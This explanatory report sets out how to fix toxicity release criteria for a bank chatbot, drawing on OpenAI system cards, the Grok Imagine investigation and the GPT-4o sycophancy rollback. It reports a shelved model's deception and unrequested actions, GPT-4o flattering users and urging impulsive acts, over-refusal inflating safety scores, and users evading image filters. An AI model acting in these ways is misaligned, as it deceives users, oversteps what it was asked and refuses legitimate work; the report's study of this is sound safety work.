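| Maximum rate | An upper 95 per cent confidence limit of 30 toxic replies per 100,000 in each language |
| Severe failures | No ethnic slur or threat against a customer, either in the ordinary test or in 200 hours of red teaming |
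| Usefulness | Refusals of no more than 2 per cent of harmless requests |
| Decision-maker | The head of customer service, by name, after advice from reviewers who didn't build the chatbot |

The version has to be exact because different versions of a model can share a name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, ChatGPT switched to a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while the coding tool Codex kept an older version with the same name.

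Safeguards can also differ between set-ups of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests for biological misuse on several set-ups of one model. An early set-up with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while set-ups with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without those classifiers. Although these tests concerned biology, a toxicity result for one set-up is an equally weak reason to release another.

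The limit on refusals exists because a chatbot can score well on toxicity tests by refusing any awkward request. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores in jailbreak tests may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, which also affects legitimate requests.

Severe failures need their own rule because an average lets small improvements outweigh a serious new failure. A version that swears half as often but occasionally uses an ethnic slur would have a better toxicity rate than the old one. But a team could meet the rule by searching less and finding fewer slurs, so the criterion has to specify the amount of red teaming as well as the result.

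### Why the criterion comes before the results

A team that sees the toxicity score before setting the release criterion can usually find a criterion that the score meets. It can raise the limit, leave out a language, change the classifier or decide that the worst prompts were unrealistic. This can happen without bad faith, because each change may look reasonable by itself.

Repeated testing has a similar effect. If the chatbot's true rate is exactly at the bank's limit, it would pass a single test at most about 5 per cent of the time. Over ten separate tests, the chance of at least one pass could reach 40 per cent. The criterion should limit how many retests the team may run, and the record should include any that the chatbot fails.

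A criterion can turn out to be wrong. The bank might discover that its staff had counted replies that only quoted a customer's complaint, which would not be a good reason to cancel a launch. The decision-maker can make an exception, but should record the reason and keep the original result with it.

### Passing on average and failing in Polish

Suppose the bank generates 100,000 test replies, and staff confirm 14 of them as toxic.

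| Language | Replies tested | Toxic replies | Rate per 100,000 | Upper 95% limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80,000 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Spanish | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 47 |
| Polish | 10,000 | 9 | 90 | 157 |
| All | 100,000 | 14 | 14 | 22 |

The chatbot abuses Polish-speaking customers 18 times as often as English-speaking ones. Four-fifths of the test was in English, so the average mostly reflects the English results. The upper limit for all languages together is 22, so a criterion based on the average would let the bank launch everywhere.

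The Spanish result is inconclusive. In a test of only 10,000 replies, a chatbot can meet the limit only if none of them are toxic. Even if its true rate were 10 toxic replies per 100,000, well within what the bank accepts, it would pass only about 37 per cent of the time. With 50,000 replies, it would pass about 93 per cent of the time. The bank should have planned a larger Spanish test, and now needs to run one on fresh prompts.

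The English version's rate of toxic replies is low enough to pass. But suppose one of its four toxic replies used an ethnic slur against a customer who had asked about sending money abroad. The rule on severe failures would then block the English launch too, until the bank had found the cause, added a strict filter for slurs and tested the new version.

If that test goes well, the bank can launch in English, delay Spanish until the larger test is done, and leave Polish-speaking customers with human staff while it looks for the fault. Customers can still type Polish into the English chatbot even if the menu doesn't offer it, so the software has to detect the language and pass the conversation to a person. Cancelling the Polish version would make sense if repairs kept failing, or if fixing it cost more than employing the staff it was meant to help.

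### What guidance and company policies require

The Generative AI Profile, voluntary guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024, supports criteria of this kind. It lists hateful and abusive content among the risks of generative AI, and suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds and review them as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment. It also recommends having a plan to halt or deactivate a system. It does not specify what the thresholds should be, so an organisation could follow all of this guidance and still choose a very lenient one.

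Bank regulators have been more specific about who should be able to object. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on models that banks use for purposes such as estimating credit losses. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough influence to get it changed. If the reviewers found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict it until they were fixed. The guidance wasn't written for chatbots and set no toxicity limit, but a bank could use the same arrangement for a chatbot, since the team that built it has the most to gain from a launch.

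The best-known release policies of AI companies mainly cover catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrate on severe risks, so none of the three is much help in deciding what rate of insults or similar toxic outputs is acceptable.

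OpenAI's policy shows one way to use a threshold. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI published four biology tests, each with a threshold for "High" capability. The model exceeded two of the thresholds and fell short of the other two. It scored 50.6 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, where the threshold was 31. OpenAI treated the model as High and released it with extra safeguards, after an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient.

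Crossing the threshold therefore led to more protection rather than cancellation. A deployer could set toxicity thresholds that work the same way. For example, the bank might launch without a human reviewer if the rate is below 10 toxic replies per 100,000, require a reviewer for sensitive subjects if it is between 10 and 30, and not launch if it is above 30.

### Hate and harassment in OpenAI's system cards

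OpenAI compares new models with earlier ones on hate and harassment. The table shows the share of replies its graders did not find unsafe in its set of deliberately hard conversations.

| New model | Category | Score of the earlier model | Score of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant (December 2025) | Harassment | 83.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant (December 2025) | Hate | 89.7% | 80.2% |
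| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Hate, merged with harassment | 100% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | Hate | 96.5% | 96.5% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant even though its failure rate on the hate test had nearly doubled, from 10.3 to 19.8 per cent. Ordinary users would have encountered hate far less often than that. The rows aren't comparable with each other, because OpenAI changes its test sets and graders between system cards.

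Comparing each model only with the one before also allows standards to slip. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2 per cent in August, better than the 96.5 per cent of the June model it replaced, but the May model had scored 100 per cent. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sol and the June model on hate, and all of these changes may be noise. A real decline could still go unnoticed if each step were too small to detect. To prevent this, a deployer can set a fixed limit or compare every new version with the same old one.

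OpenAI refers to an absolute standard. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that violations of its policy on sexual content would rise by 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of conversation turns. It concluded that the rate remained low and the model "meets our safety bar in this area". The card gives no figure for that bar, so outsiders can't tell what rate would have delayed the release. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI describing its published evaluations as "one part of our decision-making".

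OpenAI sometimes releases a model with limits. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on sexual content fell from 97.0 to 91.4 per cent. OpenAI launched it with an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, and applied tighter restrictions for people it believed to be under 18. Its new tests for teenagers covered six areas, including eating disorders and gore, but not hate or harassment, so a company that offers a chatbot to schools would have to run its own tests for bullying.

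The July card also forecasts how often GPT-5.6 Sol would violate OpenAI's policies in ChatGPT, which is much closer to what a release criterion needs. OpenAI took a random sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each one, and used automatic labels to count violations. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a service with 10 million turns a day would produce about 860 violations daily. The forecast covers the model's own outputs, so filters could reduce how many violations reach users.

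The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed this shift towards real traffic, arguing that hateful statements obtained through a jailbreak matter little if hateful outputs are rare in practice. That seems right for choosing a maximum rate, but it is less convincing for severe failures, since someone who uses a jailbreak to write threats can send them to someone else.

OpenAI's forecast has several weaknesses. The sample included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images. The automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with that model's real use. The typical rate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in the rarer categories. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 before launch, because it had since changed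 its method. The bank would also have to run the same procedure on its own old conversations, since its customers may not behave like ChatGPT's users.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

Test results can stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons, neither of which was toxicity. The model had shown high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back.

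Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably had a real commercial cost for OpenAI, which had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). However, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so for customers the cancellation meant a delay of some weeks.

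Outside experts welcomed the decision but didn't think the company's own account was enough. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to determine how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to do. He added that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

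The case is encouraging but weak evidence about toxicity. It shows that OpenAI has the authority and willingness to stop a launch over test results. It doesn't show how bad a hate score would have to be to stop one, and the release of GPT-5.2 Instant suggests that the score may have to be very bad.

### Widening access in stages

A staged rollout gives a system to a small share of users first, and to more only if monitoring shows acceptable results. For the bank, a rollout to 1 per cent of customers would produce about 100 replies a day.

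This catches large faults quickly. If a bad instruction made one reply in 200 toxic, there would be a 39 per cent chance of at least one toxic reply in the first 100, and a 97 per cent chance within a week. Rare faults take much longer to detect. To show that the rate is below 30 per 100,000, the bank would need about 10,000 replies with no toxic ones, which would take 100 days at 1 per cent of customers and ten days at 10 per cent. It makes sense to spend a week at 1 per cent looking for gross failures and then stay longer at 10 per cent, instead of widening access every few days because nothing has gone wrong yet.

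The choice of first users also matters. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and continued testing before the wider release. GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations and, within days, to paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Trusted partners can find many faults, but they are unlikely to send the model abusive messages for amusement. To learn about toxicity, a deployer should choose the first users at random and keep a similar group on the old version. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a rise in abuse came from the new version or from customers being angrier that week.

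The same procedure should apply to changes to system prompts and filters. If xAI had first tried its faulty Grok update on 1 per cent of replies, it might have seen the antisemitic abuse when Grok had posted far less of it.

### What monitoring adds and misses

Once people are using a system, the deployer can learn things that no earlier test could have shown. Users invent insults, coordinate attempts to provoke the chatbot and have much longer conversations than testers do. The documents the system retrieves also change. Barez points out more generally that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation.

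Results from live use can also conflict with test results. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1 per cent on simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 96.7 per cent for the previous model. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. The test may have exaggerated the problem, or the online experiments may have missed it. OpenAI planned to keep monitoring after launch to find out.

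The bank needs two samples of live replies. It can use a random sample to estimate the toxicity rate, and a sample of replies flagged by a classifier to find particular failures. It can't estimate the rate from the flagged sample, because that sample excludes every reply the classifier didn't flag. It also can't rely on the flagged sample alone to find failures, since the classifier may miss a new insult.

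User reports can fill some of that gap, but most people don't report what they see. If one in 20 customers reports the abuse they receive, three reports mean about 60 cases. The bank won't know the true fraction at first, but it can estimate it by comparing reports with its random sample from the same weeks. Some abuse produces no reports. A user who asked for an insulting poem about a classmate won't complain about getting one, and the classmate may never learn where it came from.

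Privacy limits both samples. Customers may not have agreed to let staff read their conversations, and those who do agree may differ from those who don't. People discussing debt or illness seem especially likely to refuse, and abuse may harm them most. The bank can remove names and account numbers before anyone reads a conversation, or have software check the conversations instead, but software that uses the same classifier as the filter will miss the same abuse.

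### Rolling back, removing a feature and withdrawing

The bank should decide before launch what would make it return to the previous version. Suppose it checks 1,000 random replies a day and rolls back if it confirms at least four toxic ones in a week. If the true rate were an acceptable 10 per 100,000, this trigger would go off by chance about once every three years. If the rate were 90 per 100,000, as in the Polish test, it would have an 87 per cent chance of going off in the first week. A trigger of one toxic reply would be faster, but at the acceptable rate it would go off in half of all weeks, and staff would soon ignore it.

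One confirmed case of a severe failure is enough to act on. The person on duty needs the authority to switch the chatbot off without waiting for a meeting. xAI's faulty update went live late at night, when few managers are likely to be working.

To be able to roll back, the bank also has to keep the old system prompt, filters and documents together with the old model, because the old model with the new instructions is another untested product. If the bank rents a closed model, the developer may already have retired the old version. The bank would then send customers to human staff instead, so it needs enough staff to handle the extra work.

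Removing one feature is often better than withdrawing the whole product. If the abuse occurs only when the chatbot comments on photographs that customers upload, the bank can stop accepting photographs and leave the rest running. xAI did something similar when it paused Grok's replies on X. Withdrawing the whole system is safer when the bank can't tell which part is causing the abuse, or when abuse appears across several features.

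None of these measures helps the people who have already received the abuse. The bank can apologise and correct the customer's record, but it can't erase the customer's memory of the slur or withdraw a screenshot that others have shared. With an open model, the developer can't stop further harm from copies that people have downloaded. When a fault's harm would be hard to undo, delaying the launch by a week may therefore be better than rolling back very quickly afterwards.

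## Deciding to deploy before toxicity is measured

A release criterion can stop a launch only if the organisation is still undecided about launching when the test results arrive. By then, it may already have announced a date, signed a contract or promised the feature to investors.

### Four practices that are easy to confuse

"Deploying without testing" can describe four different practices. The table shows how each might look at the bank, and the last row shows the alternative of fixing a criterion in advance.

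| Practice | What the bank does | What a bad result could still change |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Staff ask the chatbot a few questions and launch it | Nothing, because there is no result |
| A test after the launch is settled | The bank announces a launch on June 1 and starts testing in May | The system prompt, filters and features |
| Reliance on the supplier's test | The bank cites the developer's toxicity score for the model | The choice of model |
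| A test that omits the harm | The bank measures insults to customers, but not insults that the chatbot writes about other people | The launch, but only because of harms the bank tested for |
| A criterion fixed in advance | The bank sets its limit in March, tests in April and then decides | The launch |

A late test is still useful, but less so than an early one. Suppose the bank's managers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the chatbot is acceptable and a 20 per cent chance that it is seriously abusive. Launching an acceptable chatbot brings 100 units of benefit, while launching an abusive one does 300 units of net harm. The expected value of launching without a test is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. A perfectly accurate test that can stop the launch raises this to 80, because the bank would never launch an abusive chatbot.

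If the bank has already decided to launch, the most it can do in response to the test is add a mitigation. With a filter that halves the harm, the expected value is 80 − 0.2 × 150, or 50. The test is therefore worth 60 units before the decision and 30 after it. If no mitigation works in time, the test is worth nothing after the decision.

Even if the supplier's test was careful and honest, the developer ran it without the bank's system prompt, documents or Polish-speaking customers, and, as Palia and colleagues argue, a model's test result doesn't carry over to a product built on it. A test that omits the harm is harder to spot, because the bank's files show that the actual product was tested and passed. One product can have several of these problems at once.

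A team can set a toxicity criterion in advance and still plan a launch date, as long as the date can move. One way to check whether it can move is to ask the decision-maker, before testing starts, which result would postpone the launch. If nobody can name one, the decision to launch has already been made, even if the project plan includes a final review.

### What product teams report

The closest survey evidence on these practices comes from Smith and colleagues, who interviewed and surveyed product managers. Of the 303 survey respondents, 14.2 per cent said they did adversarial testing or red teaming, 30.0 per cent tested for fairness or bias, and 25.4 per cent audited their generative AI tools. Nearly a fifth (19.8 per cent) reported no responsible-AI practice.

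These figures don't mean that 86 per cent of AI products go out without red teaming. Anyone in a product role who used generative AI at work could take part, even if they only used a chatbot to write emails, and nearly a quarter of respondents worked in product marketing. Many respondents had no system to red-team, and others may have had colleagues who did the testing.

The interviews better explain how a launch can happen without anyone checking. One manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another said a release involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool as responsible. If each team assumes this about the others, a product can pass through all of them untested. In the survey, 77 per cent named uncertainty about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge, and 37 per cent named a lack of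 incentives.

Smith and colleagues also looked at which workplaces did more testing. Their most striking result is an odds ratio of 14.44 between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. The paper's abstract describes the result as "up to fourteen times more likely", which is close to correct only when both probabilities are very small. If 3 per cent of people without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply that about 31 per cent of people with one did, roughly ten times the proportion. If 20 per cent of people without a policy did, the figure for people with one would be 78 per cent, or about four times the proportion.

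The ratio of 14 also doesn't show that writing a policy leads a company to test. Smith and colleagues controlled for industry and company size, but a company that takes safety seriously may write a policy and hire a red team for the same reason. An alarming red-team result could also prompt a company to write a policy. Smith and colleagues suggest that policies and adversarial testing may be parts of one strategy, but say their data can't confirm this. Only about 43 respondents reported adversarial testing, all the answers are self-reported, and the paper gives no confidence interval, so the true ratio could be far from 14.

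The survey questions didn't cover toxicity, or whether people tested before or after committing to a launch. Harvey and colleagues conducted too few interviews about postponed measurement to estimate how common it is. There may be no published figure for how often organisations decide to launch before they measure toxicity.

### How Grok Imagine reached the public

The best source for a detailed example is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation of Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for generating and editing images. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. The investigation concerned sexualised fake images of real people. Sexually degrading images are one kind of toxic output, but the investigation examined privacy assessments, not toxicity testing.

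People could use Grok through xAI's standalone app and website or through a chatbot inside X, the social network that X Corp. runs. On X, they could also tag the @Grok account, which replies in the thread.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI gives Grok an image model of its own, called Aurora |
| March–April 2025 | The @Grok account starts generating images on request, and then editing them |
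| July 2025 | xAI replaces Aurora with Grok Imagine, which is better at preserving a person's face when it edits a photograph |
| December 23–24, 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other users |
| December 28, 2025 | The companies start investigating sexual images that users have made without the subjects' consent |
| January 8, 2026 | xAI introduces a block on such images from the @Grok account, and limits image generation there to paying X subscribers |
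| January 14, 2026 | xAI extends the block to the other two services |
| March 2026 | X Corp. updates its privacy impact assessment to cover Grok Imagine |
| June 11, 2026 | The Commissioner publishes the findings |

X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, but it did not extend the assessment to Grok Imagine until about eight months after launching it. Aurora was worse than Grok Imagine at keeping the victim recognisable. Having only the Aurora assessment during those months was similar to relying on a supplier's test of another configuration, except that both versions were the company's own product.

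xAI's assessment came closer to the problem. It covered Grok in general and noted that someone could use a model to generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised fakes as a "low" risk. It pointed to its safeguards and to a limit on requests from people who weren't logged in, which it expected to discourage abuse or at least tie it to an account. It did not consider what would happen if large numbers of users tried at once.

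xAI also left the @Grok account out of its assessment, on the grounds that the account only gave people another route to existing functions. The Commissioner accepted that the account involved no new data processing, but thought it needed its own assessment because it posts its images in the thread, where anyone with access can see them. The same picture does more harm there than in a private window. A toxicity test that scored only the pictures would have missed this difference too.

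xAI may still have tested Grok Imagine before releasing it. The company had filters on inputs and outputs before the scandal, and it told the Commissioner that it was exploring an expansion of its "pre-release evaluations", which suggests that it already had some. The Commissioner's findings don't include any results from those evaluations. But users got around the filters within days of the new button being added, so a red team with a week to try it would probably have found some of the same weaknesses.

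The Commissioner concluded that the companies had deployed the feature without properly assessing its risks, and that strong safeguards from the outset could likely have prevented the harm at comparable cost. The second conclusion is a judgement that can't be tested, but it is plausible because the companies introduced several technical restrictions within about two weeks once they had a reason to.

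### Counting the harm afterwards

After the launch, the companies still couldn't say how much harmful content Grok had produced. When the Commissioner asked for a breakdown, X Corp. said it had removed 126 posts from X after users in Canada reported them. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the standalone service.

Outside groups estimated much larger worldwide totals. The findings cite the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised fakes between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 images of children. The Commissioner takes no position on the volume. If the estimate is right, each day before the first block would have added about 270,000 images, so the companies' response time mattered a great deal.

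X Corp. said in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but the Commissioner noted that it was unclear what total had halved. A comparison by another nonprofit, AI Forensics, was more informative. Over half of the roughly 20,000 images it analysed from the week after Christmas showed people in minimal clothing, compared with close to 10 per cent of its sample from January 13–14. Minimal clothing is a crude proxy for abuse, and the samples may differ in other ways. Still, AI Forensics made this before-and-after comparison without access to xAI's systems, and xAI did not provide a comparable one.

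The companies disagreed with the Commissioner's conclusions. They said that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, that non-consensual sexual images have no place on their services, and that they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent such images. X Corp. cited the incident in its updated assessment as evidence that its response protocol worked. The Commissioner rejected this claim because more than ten days had passed between the start of the crisis protocol and the first technical restrictions.

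The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, saying that new measures, including better detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, made a suspension unwarranted. But they agreed to annual outside audits, regular monitoring, a formal process for anticipating privacy problems, and quarterly reports with statistics. The Commissioner concluded that the complaint was well-founded and, as of June, not resolved.

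*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued the companies in November 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a lagging product, which would make the launch a deliberate choice rather than an oversight. No court has yet tested that allegation. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that "bad actors" misused the tool and that the company promptly tightened protections.

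### The European duty to assess risk first

The Canadian investigation began after the harm had occurred. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to human dignity, privacy and children's rights.

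In January 2026, the European Commission opened a case against X over Grok. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the questions under investigation, including whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening a case does not prejudge the result.

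Scott and Jahangir reported in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that X was still under investigation at the start of December. Nearly a year after the scandal, the European Commission doesn't appear to have issued preliminary findings on Grok, a stage that Meta's case took more than two and a half years to reach. Such findings set out the Commission's provisional case and give the company a chance to inspect the file and reply. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), which is about scam advertisements, describes this stage and the decision that can follow, with a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

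The duty also leaves platforms a good deal of discretion. A company has to decide whether a feature is "likely to have a critical impact" before assessing it, so a company that expects no trouble may conclude that it owes no assessment. It can also define its service narrowly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X's three earlier annual risk reports never mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although Grok was part of X's own service or a related system. X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI makes intimate fakes cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly treats them as something people make elsewhere and bring to X.

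The Act helps less with ordinary toxicity. It sets no maximum toxicity rate, and an insult can be cruel without being illegal or a systemic risk. The bank's chatbot isn't a very large platform, so the duty wouldn't apply to it. The duty does now apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as large enough for the Act's extra rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

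The EU has since gone further for one type of product, banning AI "nudification" tools from the start of December. A ban removes the need to argue about what rate is acceptable. Vergnolle, however, questions whether Europe needs new provisions more than vigorous enforcement of existing ones.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows that a company can test a product at length and still miss the harm. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Sycophancy is different from toxicity, and a sycophantic reply may contain nothing unkind.

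OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review of a new version of its model before launch. Results on standard test sets were generally good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. OpenAI launched the new version based on the users' reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

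The model did well in the trial, but users' reactions were a poor check for sycophancy because it had been trained partly to win their approval. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it believes this helped to weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. A trial that measures approval can also miss toxicity if users approve of the abuse they asked for.

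OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed only one in 100,000 of them, that would have been 5,000 people.

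Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial had good results. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly because of deception, is consistent with that promise. But OpenAI made the promise only after a failure, and it could still release a model with a kind of harm that nobody has yet listed as a reason to block a launch.

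### Reasons to deploy first

GPT-4o is also an argument for learning from deployment, since two days of real use exposed a fault that weeks of testing might have missed. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains why tests can miss such faults. Developers deliberately leave generative AI open-ended, so people use it in ways that nobody planned. A long relationship between a user and a chatbot can also develop in unexpected directions. Yet by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

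Monitoring after release has a parallel in medicine. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a database of reported side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. The vaccines had already been through trials, and monitoring caught what those trials had missed, so the example doesn't support skipping tests before release. Weidinger and colleagues argue for both testing before release and monitoring afterward, because finding a risk early allows cheaper and more thorough mitigation.

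Unpredictability is also a weak argument for deploying before measuring toxicity when the harm is predictable. xAI's own assessment had already listed the risk that someone might make sexual images of real people, so the company didn't need millions of users to discover it. At most, it needed real use to learn how many people would try and which tricks would work.

A better argument for deploying first is that a valid test may not exist. The bank might find no reliable classifier for Polish, or worry about a stereotype that shows up only across thousands of conversations. Waiting for a perfect measure could mean never launching. But a rough test is usually possible. Two Polish speakers could read several hundred replies in a few days. That sample is too small to establish a rate of 30 in 100,000, but it would reveal a chatbot that insults one customer in 50. If even a rough test is impossible,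 the bank has no evidence that the chatbot is safe, so it has reason to start with few users and avoid sensitive subjects.

A staged rollout limits the damage only when the harm stays with the people in the trial. If the bank's chatbot insults the 1 per cent of customers who can use it, the other 99 per cent are unaffected. But if 1 per cent of X's users get an image editor, they can edit anyone's photograph and post the result to everybody. The trial also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI did start small with GPT-4o, found the results encouraging and went ahead.

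### When delay is worth its cost

Testing for longer isn't automatically the cautious choice, because delay can also do harm. Suppose the bank already runs a chatbot that gives 50 toxic replies per 100,000, and a new version would give 20. At 10,000 replies a day, keeping the old version for two more weeks of testing would produce about 42 more toxic replies than switching now. Delaying a new product can also deprive people of its benefits, such as help at night for customers who have lost a card.

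How much delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how bad the possible fault is. A product might have a 98 per cent chance of bringing 100 units of benefit and a 2 per cent chance of a mild fault that does 50 units of net harm. Launching it untested has an expected value of 98 − 1, or 97 units, and a perfect test would raise that to 98. If the delay for testing loses 5 units, the test isn't worthwhile. If the fault would instead do 3,000 units of net harm, launching untested has an expected value of only 38 units, and the test adds 60, far more than the delay loses.

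Many faults in toxic text are near the mild end. A shop's chatbot that is occasionally mildly rude to a customer causes some annoyance, and the shop can apologise. A sexual image of a real teenager is near the severe end. The Commissioner's findings list damage to reputation, bullying, extortion and loss of work among the possible consequences, and deleting the original post doesn't remove the copies.

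This arithmetic counts a benefit to one person as making up for harm to another, and the person harmed may reasonably object. A customer can at least read a warning before joining a trial, but the people in the photographs had no such choice. Some had never used Grok, and some hadn't posted the picture themselves. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take the drug, so in this respect the comparison with drug trials counts against deploying first.

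A launch also shifts the burden of proof. The people who want to release a product have to show that it is ready, but once it is out, those who want to withdraw it have to show that the harm outweighs the loss to paying customers. Withdrawal is also a public admission of error. The refusal to suspend Grok Imagine fits this pattern, though the companies' stated reason was that their new safeguards were enough. Commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, but it had an older version ready, so ChatGPT never had to close.

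Letting people use a system before properly measuring its toxicity can still be appropriate. The bank could invite 200 adult employees to use the chatbot for a month, after telling them that it may be offensive and that they can decline. It could keep the conversations private to the trial, let participants report abuse with one click, and leave out any feature that produces content about other people. The pilot would give the bank realistic prompts for its formal test. To keep the pilot from becoming a launch by default, the bank would set its release criterion beforehand and not promise customers a launch date until it has the test results.
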